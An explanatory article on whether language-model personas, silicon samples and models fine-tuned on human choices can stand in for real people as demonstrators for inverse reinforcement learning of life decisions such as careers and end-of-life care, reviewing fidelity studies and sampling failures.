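# Simulated humans and language-model personas as substitute demonstrators for life choices

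## Why consider simulated people as a source of life choices?

Simulated people are computer models that answer questions or make decisions in place of real people. Most now run on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A researcher can instruct a language model to reply as a particular kind of person. Social scientists use simulated people mainly as stand-ins for survey respondents. A more ambitious use would be to treat their decisions as evidence of what people value, especially in choices each person makes only a few times, such as which career to enter, whom to marry, or whether to accept another round of treatment near the end of life.

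The idea belongs to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the branch of machine learning that infers what people value from what they choose. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores situations and actions, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. This suits chess, where the rule is obviously 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody can write such a rule for a good working life, or even for scrambling an egg, an example that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by the economists Rawat and Rust (2026), takes from earlier work. IRL instead starts from a demonstration, which is an observed choice or sequence of choices by a person called the demonstrator, and looks for a reward function under which that choice makes sense.

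### From a choice to a value

Suppose a thirty-year-old hospital nurse decides to stay on her ward rather than leave to train as a teacher. Her choice is a demonstration, but an algorithm can't learn anything from it without a theory of how her choice depends on her values.

The standard theory describes her situation in a given year as a state, s, which covers her age, qualifications, savings and whatever else matters to the decision. Her action is a. The reward r(s, a) measures how much she values a year of doing a in situation s, with the pay, the tiredness and the pride all folded into one number. Rawat and Rust assume that she acts to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

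r(s₀, a₀) + β·r(s₁, a₁) + β²·r(s₂, a₂) + …

The subscripts count years from now. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If β is 0.95, a reward thirty years away counts about a fifth as much as the same reward today. The sum is an expected value because she cannot be sure what her choice will lead to. A school may or may not hire her, so calculating the sum requires a probability for each possible next state.

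From these pieces one can calculate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a now: this year's reward plus the discounted value of everything she can expect afterwards. If people always took the option with the highest Q, two nurses with identical records would always choose alike. Real people do not, so the theory adds some noise through the softmax rule:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) ÷ the sum of exp(Q(s, a′)/σ) over every available option a′

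Here π(a | s) is the probability that a person in state s chooses a. The exponential function, exp, turns every score into a positive number, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. The number σ sets the amount of noise, so a person chooses better options more often, but not always. In an invented example, staying is worth 10 to the nurse and retraining is worth 9. She stays with a probability of 98% when σ is 0.25, 73% when σ is 1, and 55% when σ is 5.

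Learning reverses the calculation by inferring a reward function from recorded choices. The algorithm starts with a guess, such as the weights nurses place on pay, hours and holidays. It works out which choices people with those weights would make, compares them with the recorded choices, adjusts the weights and tries again. In a common version, it stops when the simulated nurses accumulate, on average, the same pay and hours as the real ones, though several reward functions may still fit equally well.

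Copying the choices directly would be easier, but a copy is a poor guide once circumstances change. Rawat and Rust use the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that it is hard to tell from past sales what Danes would buy under a lower tax. Economists estimated buyers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do at other rates. A reward function for the nurse could be used in the same way to compute what the nurse would do if teachers' pay rose by half.

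As the Danish study suggests, economists were doing this before the machine-learning version existed. They call their method dynamic discrete choice, and it dates from the 1980s. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that it and the usual form of IRL are the same probabilistic model. The two fields explain the noise in choices differently. Economists assume that the nurse picks the best option in light of something the researcher does not know, perhaps a quarrel with the ward manager. Computer scientists usually treat her as choosing at random with certain probabilities. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, point out that both accounts lead to identical inferred rewards. The difference could still matter to anyone acting on her behalf, who should respect a choice made for a hidden reason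 but correct a slip, and who cannot distinguish the two from the equation.

### Why a career is harder to learn from than a car journey

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works well where people make the same kind of choice many times. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) used it to learn which routes travellers prefer. Each stretch of road is a state, each turn is an action, and the worldwide network has about 200 million states. The demonstrations were trips that users made with navigation switched on, and the fitted rewards reflect how people trade travel time against factors such as distance and road type. Rawat and Rust report that the model used 110 million trips and a reward function with 360 million parameters. Route accuracy improved by 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers. In the worldwide driving test, however, the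 predicted route exactly matched the traveller's route in only about half of cases, up from 43% for a hand-designed rule based on travel time and penalties.

A driver's choice of road also gives unusually clear evidence, because the trip ends within the hour and the map shows every road the driver could have taken instead.

Nothing comparable exists for careers. According to *Job Mobility and the Careers of Young Men*, a typical young man works for seven employers in his first ten years in the labour market, about two-thirds of all the jobs he will ever hold. That makes ten or eleven in a lifetime, and other life choices can be rarer, since a person may marry only once. Under the softmax rule, a single choice reveals little about a person's preferences. If the nurse could face the same decision a hundred times, the share of times she stayed would give a fairly good estimate of the gap between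 her two options. For a true gap of 1, with σ at 1, the typical error would be about 0.2. If she chooses only once and stays, the best-fitting gap is infinite, because a stronger preference for the ward always makes staying more probable.

People's life choices can take years to play out, which makes it harder to infer what they value. *Data for IRL*, a post summarising a project from a Swiss summer programme on existential risk, gives an example in which the learner sees only the first part of a plan and the reward could lie in any of six places. Similarly, a nurse's decade of night shifts might be a step towards a senior post, a way of paying school fees or something she enjoys for its own sake. She might be fifty before the answer is clear. The post adds that people's values shift over such periods, so the record may reflect values she no longer holds.

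The denominator of the softmax formula is also hard to fill in, because it sums over every option available. Employment records list the job a person took, but seldom an offer she declined, let alone a course she looked up and never mentioned to anyone. Some options that look available were never open to her. If she could not live for a year without a salary, or if her visa tied her to the hospital, retraining does not belong in the sum, and an algorithm that includes it will treat a constraint as a preference. *Data for IRL* lists related cases in which people act against their own values because of social norms, temptation or manipulation.

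The nurse's beliefs may be the hardest part. Suppose she stays in nursing because she wrongly thinks that schools in her city never hire teachers over thirty. An algorithm that assumes she knows the true odds will infer that she does not much want to teach. Economists usually handle this problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which Rawat and Rust describe as a strong assumption. They cite a study of professional tennis players that did without it. The reward was known, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so the researchers could infer the players' beliefs from where they aimed their serves. In the nurse's case, neither the reward nor the belief is known in advance.

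### What the real records can do

Despite these difficulties, researchers have data on people's lives. Panel surveys question the same people year after year, following tens of thousands of them through jobs, marriages and children. Economists have been estimating preferences from such surveys for decades.

The classic case is Keane and Wolpin's *The Career Decisions of Young Men* (1997), which used eleven years of observations on young men from an American survey that began in 1979. University of Wisconsin lecture notes of the same title (2014) set out the basic model. From the age of sixteen, each man chooses one of five options every year: blue-collar work, white-collar work, the military, school or staying at home. Each option has its own reward, and a year of work or school changes what he can earn later. Keane and Wolpin found that an extended version of the model fitted the men's schooling,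 occupations and wages very well and gave reasonable forecasts of their later work and pay. Others have since added marriage and divorce to models of this kind. Rawat and Rust also cite work in which a model estimated only on the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour, a much harder test than fitting existing data.

The method draws part of its strength from treating each year the nurse stays as a new decision, which turns a handful of career moves into a decade of data. But the usual version of the model assumes that the unrecorded influences on her choice are independent from year to year. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and attribute it to the need to keep the computation manageable. If she stays for ten years because of a sick parent whom the survey never asked about, the model treats those years as ten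 separate pieces of evidence that she prefers the ward.

The other source of strength is pooling choices across people. *Data for IRL* argues that because people share many values, other people's choices can serve as a starting point for estimating the values of someone who has made few choices of her own. This works only to the extent that their values are shared. Suppose that 73 of 100 similar nurses stay. Each may have been 73% likely to stay, or 73 may be nurses who would always stay and 27 nurses who would always leave. One choice per nurse is not enough to distinguish these cases, and if the second is true, an assistant that assumed the first would advise the 27 badly. Repeated choices by the same nurse would distinguish them. A panel study provides some repetition, but each year the nurse is older and more experienced, and perhaps has a child, so she is not facing the same choice again.

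Records of people's lives are plentiful, but they don't show the same person making the same choice again, or what that person would have chosen under other conditions, such as a nurse with a year's savings or a guaranteed teaching post. Rawat and Rust call it a luxury to run experiments that observe how people's behaviour changes across environments. For marriage or end-of-life care, such experiments would mostly be impossible, and often unethical.

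### What simulated people might add

Simulation looks attractive because, in principle, it removes most of these difficulties. A researcher can present the nurse's decision to a simulated nurse a thousand times. She can state every option, specify what the nurse believes about her chances, and ask again with her mortgage paid off.

These problems disappear only if the simulated nurse chooses as the real one would. A thousand answers from a poor imitation give a very precise estimate of the wrong values. Even a perfect imitation would leave some problems unsolved. In the discussion under *Data for IRL*, one reader replied that some of the problems it lists look solvable with reasonable effort, and that the central ones are that people plan badly and do not know what an AI system knows. The reader also doubted that IRL was the right tool and expected more from asking people to compare outcomes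 directly. The objection has some force for simulation, because a perfect copy of a nurse who is mistaken about the job market will repeat her mistake every time she is asked. The researcher can correct the belief in the simulation, but only after finding out what it was.

Four kinds of simulated people could stand in for real people as demonstrators of life choices. The simplest is a language model given a persona, which is a description of a person that can range from one line of demographics to a long interview transcript. The second is a silicon sample, in which simulated answers from many personas replace a survey sample. The third is a model that learns from records of real lives, such as jobs, moves and illnesses, and predicts the events that come next. The fourth is a population of simulated agents that interact over time, so that one agent's choice can change the options open to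 others.

Whether simulated people can stand in for real demonstrators depends on what they need to match: what a group says, what an individual says, what she does, or what she values. Suppose 27% of a simulated sample of nurses say they would retrain, the same share as in a real survey. The sample matches what the group says, but it could still pick the wrong 27 nurses in every hundred. It would then be wrong about 54 of them, the 27 it mistakes for retrainers and the 27 real retrainers it misses. Matching what a particular nurse says is therefore a separate and harder test. Her answer may also differ from what she does when the application form is in front of her and the rent is due. What she does may differ from what she values if she was short of money, misinformed, or tired that week. Researchers can check the first two against a survey and the third against an employment record, but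 they can only infer what she values from what she says and does.

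## How does a language model choose on behalf of a described person?

A language model chooses for a described person by continuing a text. The researcher writes a description of the person, the choice that person faces, and the opening of the person's answer. The model then calculates which answers are likely to come next. Suppose a hospital four hours away offers the thirty-year-old nurse a job that pays a fifth more. Her parents are in their seventies, and her father has begun to need help with stairs and shopping. She can take the job or stay near them.

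### One choice from start to finish

The researcher first gives the model a persona, for example by telling it that it is a single thirty-year-old nurse who rents a flat ten minutes from her parents. The researcher then describes a job offer and asks the model to reply with one letter, A for taking the job or B for staying.

The model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary by how well it would follow the text so far. The softmax rule turns these scores into probabilities, using the temperature T, which the researcher sets, in place of σ. The model then draws one answer at random according to these probabilities.

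Suppose the model gives 54% to B, 36% to A and the remaining 10% to everything else, such as the start of an explanation. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) divided the probability of each permitted answer by the total for all permitted answers, which they called the validity rate. For the nurse, the total is 90%, so the chance of staying is 54 divided by 90, or 60%. They advised rewording a prompt until the validity rate is close to 1 before looking at any results, so that nobody rewords it until the results look right.

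The alternative is to ask the question 100 times and count the answers. About 54 should be B and 36 A. Leaving out the other ten or so again gives a share of about 60% for staying, give or take five percentage points. An IRL algorithm can then infer from the odds of 60 to 40 that the nurse values staying more than leaving by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, in units of the noise σ.

That figure depends on the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's learned probabilities unchanged, while 0.5 raises the 60% to 69% and 2 lowers it to 55%. Halving the temperature therefore doubles the inferred strength of the nurse's preference, although nothing about the nurse has changed. Answers also shifted with the format of the role or the phrasing of the prompt in several studies listed in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026). A careful researcher would at least swap the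 labels A and B in half the calls.

### Why training on text might be enough

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text, much of which concerns people making decisions. A model can better predict how a message continues after "Dad can't manage the stairs any more, and the hospital wants an answer by Friday" if it has learned how people in that position tend to decide. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) make this case for economics in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, first drafted in 2023. The training text includes people discussing how to bargain, how many hours to work and how to negotiate a job offer, as well as most published social science.

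The published research is useful, but a model may repeat a famous result from memory and appear to simulate it. Horton and colleagues checked for this by translating one scenario into ten languages and changing its details. Aher and colleagues wrote new versions of three of their four classic experiments.

Aher and colleagues also framed the task as text completion. They gave the model an unfinished record of an experiment in which a Ms. Olson was asked whether a sentence was grammatical, and the model filled in her answer. They simulated other participants by changing the name.

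Few users deal with a base model directly, because developers usually train it further to follow requests and give answers that raters approve of. The result is called an instruction-tuned model. This further training does not reward the model simply for continuing a text as its writer would have. Aher and colleagues saw an effect of this when they asked simulated participants to estimate obscure quantities. With recent models, most participants gave exactly the right answer, such as 660 °C for the melting point of aluminium. Earlier models did not show this pattern, and the researchers suspected that it came from training models to be more truthful.

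Much larger comparisons now support the suspicion. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability different models assigned to the participants' actual responses. In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted these responses better than the version with further training. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. These effects are small, but in the Qwen family of open models, the gap for instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even as the base models improved.

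Excessive certainty is only part of the explanation. After further training, the models' favourite answer also matched the human one less often, which would not have happened if the training had only made them more confident. The largest losses came in language and reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that people reason with shortcuts and biases, that a base model may pick these up, and that later training for correct answers then removes them. A nurse's decision about her parents has no correct answer to train towards, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

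### What to tell the model about the person

The simplest persona is a line of demographics, such as "a thirty-year-old single nurse". Many thousands of people fit that description, so the model has to supply everything else about the person it is choosing for. According to *Anamnesis* (2026), which describes a platform for simulated surveys, short lists of attributes tend to produce stereotyped or flattened answers that miss the variation within a group.

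A backstory adds details about the persona's life, such as where the nurse grew up, why she chose nursing, and how she gets on with her sister. If the researcher invents these details, they make the persona more specific without making it a real person. A long interview provides details from a real person, but someone has to conduct it, and the best-known version takes two hours per person. The studies cited in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* suggest that backstories improve the match to a group's spread of answers and that interviews help to simulate individuals.

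Another approach is to show the model the person's answers to other questions. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BehaviorBench* with a 50-item personality questionnaire. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted 32.4% of answers correctly when given only a respondent's demographics, 43.1% when given their answers to earlier questions, and 48.0% when given all their other answers. The best of the 20 models reached 49.0% in that last condition. Questions on a personality test overlap heavily, so the nurse's other answers would probably help less in predicting a decision about moving to another city.

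Descriptions made much less difference in the experiments that Binz and colleagues collected. They put a short mock interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire scores. This changed predictive accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. The description may have added little because the transcript already contained the participant's earlier responses. If the same holds for life choices, a record of the nurse turning down a previous move would help predict her choice more than her age and occupation would.

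### Training a model on recorded human decisions

Fine-tuning, unlike all these methods, changes the model itself by training it further on records of what people did. The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain text, including the instructions and what each participant saw and chose. The collection, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people.

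The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They froze its parameters and trained new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. During training they counted errors only on the tokens that recorded a human response, so the model learned to predict people's choices rather than the wording of the instructions. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

They then tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had held back. The score was the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, against 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. This means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychological models. It also beat Llama on tasks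 outside the training data, including a logical reasoning test. In the later and larger comparison by Binz and colleagues, Centaur improved on new tasks by 0.28 standard deviations, which shows that further training can make a model more human-like if human behaviour is the target.

Predicting the next choice is easier than producing a believable series of choices. When Centaur predicts a choice, it is given the person's real choices on every earlier turn. A simulated nurse would have only her own simulated choices to go on. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested this with a game in which one of two options pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds switch without warning after 50 turns. People notice and switch options. Centaur predicted people's choices better than Llama did, but when it played on its own, it adapted less than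 people do, and in some runs it never switched.

The Centaur team had run similar tests and reported more favorable results. In a task where players can explore two options before settling on one, Centaur's average score was 54.1, close to the human average of 52.8. But people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn, and Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur failed to reproduce this pattern. For career choices, the pattern matters more than the average score because the benefits of an early move come only later.

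It is also unclear how much a model like Centaur uses the meaning of a task. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a possible shortcut, in which a model picks up recurring patterns of choices and feedback and ignores the meaning of the words. A model that relied on this shortcut would be of little use for the nurse's decision, because that decision has no series of earlier trials.

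Centaur also could not learn whether someone who takes risks in one game takes them in another, because Psych-101 does not link the same person across different experiments. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected the missing data. They built 12 tasks of four kinds: learning which option pays best, weighing risks and delays, inferring structure, and sharing money with others. Each participant did three tasks from each of two kinds. The public dataset holds 261,551 decisions by 591 people.

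The researchers first trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on Psych-101 to produce their own version of Centaur. They then trained it on pairs of tasks. Given descriptions of both tasks and everything a participant did in the first, the model had to predict the same participant's choices in the second.

The most informative test replaced the participant's record with someone else's. On tasks about risk and delay, the error score was 0.790 with the participant's own record, 0.858 with another person's and 0.889 with no record. The participant's own record also gave the lowest error in the other three kinds of task, though the margin was as small as 0.006 on tasks that involved inferring structure. A person's behaviour in one setting therefore helps somewhat to predict their behaviour in another.

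The gains shrank when the second task was absent from the training data. On choices between smaller immediate and larger delayed rewards, the score moved only from 0.294 to 0.292, and on one gambling task it got slightly worse. To predict whether someone would move away from ageing parents, a model of this kind would probably need training data on people who had faced a similar choice, but the method was supposed to replace such data.

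### Ways of reading out the choice

A single sampled answer shows which option the simulated nurse chose, but not how close the decision was. Repeating the question can be a very poor way to find out. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests to Llama 3.3 70B for one flight destination produced only two different destinations, while a single request for the whole distribution produced 35.

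The probabilities of the answer tokens give, in one call, the distribution of answers that endless sampling would produce. They suit base models, but in instruction-tuned models they tend to concentrate on one or two answers, far more sharply than human opinion does, as *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes. *SimBench* (2025) compared these probabilities with percentages that the model writes out for each option, and the written percentages were more accurate for every instruction-tuned model tested.

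The evidence so far is discouraging about asking the model to reason before it chooses, even though the nurse would surely think about a hard decision. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found that reasoning step by step left simulated survey answers largely unchanged, partly because the models did not work out how much weight to give each personal characteristic. In experiments by Asano and colleagues, reasoning raised the unmodified Qwen3-8B's error from 0.754 to 0.959 when it predicted choices about risk and delay from a different kind of task. Those were laboratory choices, and people may deliberate more over a move than over a gamble for points.

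Written percentages are ambiguous when the prompt contains a persona. The template in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) tells the model that it is a particular individual and then asks what percentage it would assign to each option. A reply of 60% for staying could describe one nurse who is torn, or a group of nurses who have each made up their minds, 60% of them to stay. The same ambiguity arises when real nurses each choose only once.

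### Models that can describe a distribution but not sample from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, showed the failure of repeated sampling in its simplest form. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, then asked it 200 times at a temperature of 1. It answered A every time. When they reversed the percentages, it switched to B, so it was responding to the instruction. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls.

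The error measure was total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into another. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap, so always answering A when the target is a 70/30 split scores 0.30. Across five target distributions, eight prompts that asked for one answer per call had average errors between 0.43 and 0.52. The eight included prompts with worked examples, warnings about the bias and step-by-step reasoning. Two prompts that asked the model to describe the distribution in a single call had errors of 0.03.

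Raising the temperature could not fix this. For some targets, the scores of the top two answers differed by more than 14. Recovering a 70/30 split from a gap of that size would require a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2.

The next experiment compared simulated answers with real opinions on 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. In the usual procedure, 100 personas, each defined by six demographic attributes, answer every question once. Their answers differed from the real distribution by 0.46. A single request for the population's answers, without personas, reduced the error to 0.22. Using personas copied from actual respondents did not help.

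When researchers put the same question to the same persona 50 times, 57% of the persona–question pairs they tried gave an identical answer every time. Horton and colleagues had found similar consistency with simple political personas and GPT-4, where about half the combinations produced the same answer in all 100 calls. Such consistency can be realistic, since a real nurse who had made up her mind would also answer the same way 50 times. It becomes a fault when six attributes stand for thousands of people who disagree, because every call then gives the same one of their answers.

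Jang and colleagues also tracked how the problem grows during training, using OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage. The error was 0.24 for the base model and rose to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences between answers and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. In a separate comparison using a Qwen base model, instruction tuning raised the error from 0.20 to 0.54, whereas extra training on code did not harm sampling. Even base models failed on both of the more complicated targets.

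Models newer than GPT-4o show the same gap. In tests by Huang and colleagues, most general-purpose models, including those released in 2026, described the distribution of human answers more accurately than they reproduced it by answering one at a time. Given only demographics, GPT-5.6 Sol had an error of 0.88 on the personality questionnaire when it sampled answers and 0.39 when it described the distribution. Centaur, which was trained on individual human choices, showed the reverse, with errors of 0.43 and 0.78. This training appears to preserve the ability to sample. Across nine tasks, Centaur's answers had 93% of the human spread, compared with 53% to 70% for the leading general-purpose models. However, it was poor at predicting which person would give which answer, ranking 18th of 20.

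A description is enough for a researcher who wants to know what share of nurses would take the job. IRL often needs individual choices, such as those of a single simulated nurse who takes the job, hears that her father has fallen, and decides whether to come home. For cases that need separate answers, Jang and colleagues propose varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona from call to call. This reduced the error on the Pew questions from 0.46 to 0.36. It also brought the differences between Democratic and Republican personas closer to the real ones, so the added variation was not pure noise. But the variation comes from the wording of the prompt, and an algorithm that treats it as a sign of how strongly the nurse prefers one option would still partly measure the model's sensitivity to the order of A and B.

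## Do simulated samples answer as groups of people do?

A silicon sample uses many personas in place of survey respondents. Its basic test is aggregate fidelity, or how closely the simulated answers match the averages and distributions of a human group's answers.

### The first claim and the early objections

Argyle and colleagues proposed silicon samples in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, detailed backstories of Americans and had it answer for them, including on how they would vote. The answers came close to the real distributions for some surveys and some parts of the population, according to *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026). Argyle and colleagues called this match algorithmic fidelity. They argued that a language model contains many different patterns linking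 people's ideas, attitudes and circumstances, so their claim covered both average answers and which opinions tend to go together.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models' answers with those of Americans on 1,498 questions from Pew surveys and found that agreement varied widely between questions and demographic groups. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee et al., 2024) found that simulated answers varied less than human ones and that the relationships between answers differed from those in human data. Results also changed when the researchers reworded the prompt or the developer updated the model. Bisbee and colleagues warned that a simulated sample could match human averages well and still mislead anyone who drew conclusions from it.

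### Predicting the results of experiments

The strongest favourable evidence comes from *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). They collected 70 survey experiments, all with nationally representative American samples and plans registered in advance. In a typical survey experiment, each participant reads one of two messages, and everyone answers the same question. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers. The 70 experiments included 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

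The team gave GPT-4 the materials from each experiment and asked it to answer as a member of the sample. Each fictional participant had a profile giving their age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report on the study in the German newspaper taz. The researchers then compared the simulated answers across conditions, as they would have compared real ones.

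The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by the same team (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different count of 476 effects and 105,165 participants. At that correlation, the predictions account for about 72% of the variation in the real effects.

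GPT-4 might have read about some of these experiments during training. Ashokkumar and colleagues looked separately at studies that nobody had published or posted by the model's training cutoff, and the correlations remained high, so memory of published results cannot explain the whole success. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* reports a similar case, in which the model made its predictions months before anyone had answered. In Ashokkumar and colleagues' study, prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also did well.

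The predictions were much less accurate about the size of effects. taz reports that GPT-4 overestimated effect sizes by a factor of about two, as human forecasters also tend to do. Correlation does not measure this error, because doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged. Correlations were also lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies (large experiments that test many interventions at once), although pooled expert forecasts did no better there.

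If a simulation exaggerates how strongly people respond to an incentive, inverse reinforcement learning will overestimate how much they value it. Suppose that an offer of free housing raises the share of real nurses who would take a distant job from 30% to 40%, but raises the simulated share from 30% to 50%. Under the softmax rule, the algorithm would infer that free housing is worth 0.85 units of noise to a nurse, when the real figure is 0.44. If the simulation inflated every effect by the same factor, the algorithm could still learn the trade-offs nurses make between pay, housing and distance, but not how consistently they choose. However, the simulation may inflate some effects more than others.

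Predicting an effect is also easier than predicting an answer. Suppose 30% of real nurses would take the job without free housing and 40% would take it with free housing, while the simulated figures are 50% and 60%. Both simulated figures are 20 points too high, but the ten-point effect is correct. A model can therefore predict the results of experiments well and still do badly on an ordinary opinion survey.

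Other studies support the general finding but show a limit that matters for life choices. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts with the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for a group of 119 human experts, but only 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Life choices depend heavily on interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, a pay rise might persuade a nurse whose parents are well but make no difference to one whose father needs help every morning.

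### Does describing the person help?

Most simulated samples rely on demographic personas, but few studies compare them with the same model given no persona. Taday Morocho and colleagues made this comparison using the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, morality and politics. They used 31 of its questions and the records of about 2,600 American respondents. For each respondent, two small open models answered the questions once with a description of up to eight characteristics, such as age, income, religion and ethnicity, and once without it.

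Giving the models a persona describing the respondent made almost no difference to how often they matched that person's real answer. Llama-2-13B matched 37.0% of answers without a persona and 36.6% with one, and Qwen3-4B matched 39.1% without and 39.8% with. Neither difference was statistically significant. Choosing at random would have matched 27.3%, so both models predicted Americans' answers better than chance.

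The personas redistributed errors. Results for most questions barely changed, but a few shifted considerably, and the largest changes tended to be in groups with few respondents. Accuracy still differed between groups. With personas, Qwen3-4B matched 40.7% of white respondents' answers and 36.8% of Black respondents' answers. Qwen3-4B and Llama-2 are both small, and Llama-2 dates from 2023, so a larger, newer model might make better use of a description.

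### A newer model in Singapore

In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) tested a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They used the Singapore part of the World Values Survey, in which 2,012 people had answered eight questions about immigration and 19 about whether acts such as divorce, tax evasion and euthanasia are ever justifiable. The researchers described each respondent with 14 characteristics and generated 30 simulated counterparts for each, or 60,360 in total.

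They did this twice. In the slow version, which most researchers use, the model answered the questions in separate calls, without access to its earlier answers. In the fast version, it answered the whole questionnaire in a single call. The fast version took about 50 hours of computing time instead of 335 and cost half as much. It was also slightly more accurate on most measures, perhaps because access to earlier answers helped the model stay consistent.

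In both versions, the simulated averages were moderately close to the real ones, differing by about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the human answers spread around their average). But the simulated answers had less than a quarter of that spread. On seven of the moral questions, including those on theft and bribery, practically every simulated Singaporean gave the strictest possible answer. Some of the variety missing from those answers may have been noise, such as respondents misreading the scale, but noise is a much less plausible explanation on questions where people seriously disagree.

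Euthanasia is one of those questions, and it bears directly on choices at the end of life. Real respondents gave it an average of 4.06 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), and the fast sample gave 4.10. But the standard deviation was 3.17 among real people and only 1.05 among simulated ones. Many Singaporeans held views near one end of the scale, while most of the simulated people held moderate views. On divorce, both simulated samples were on average about two points more accepting than the real one.

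Lam and colleagues also measured how strongly each pair of answers was linked, and checked whether the same pairs were strongly linked in the human and simulated samples. A perfect match would have given a correlation of 1, and resampling the human data gave at least 0.998. The fast sample scored 0.69 on the moral questions and 0.42 on immigration, and the slow sample scored 0.57 and 0.28. Simulated views on different aspects of immigration were less closely linked than in the human sample, while simulated moral views were, on average, more closely linked.

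### Matching whole respondents

Comparing averages and pairs of answers does not show whether any simulated respondent resembles a real person. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) tested this in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*. They treated each respondent as a list of 100 answers and, for each real respondent, found the simulated one with the closest list. Their score, the respondent coverage gap, is the distance within which 95% of the real people had a simulated neighbour, divided by the equivalent distance between real people. A score of 1 means that the simulated sample represents people as well as a second human sample would, and higher scores are worse.

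The researchers tested six language models on the American part of the World Values Survey and on the 2024 American National Election Studies, and compared them with three simple statistical methods. The first drew each answer separately at random, in proportion to how often real respondents gave it, so it could easily produce a person who attends church often but considers religion unimportant. The second, a latent class model, divided people into two types and drew answers in the same way within each type. The third, a Gaussian copula, matched how often people gave each answer and how the answers to each pair of questions were related.

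| Method | World Values Survey | Election survey |
|---|---:|---:|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Separate random draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Latent class model | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

All six language models did worse than the separate random draws. The comparison is harsh on the models, because the statistical methods used the real answers of the same people they were later scored against, while the models had only demographic details and up to three of the simulated respondent's own earlier answers. Random draws therefore can't replace a silicon sample when the survey does not yet exist. Still, it is striking that a method that doesn't account for which opinions go together produced a more realistic population.

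Kumagae and Kaneko then adjusted the simulated answers until each question had the right distribution. Scores improved to between 1.13 and 1.23, better than the random draws but worse than the other two statistical methods. Generating more simulated respondents improved scores only slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones, the three models tested at that scale still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey.

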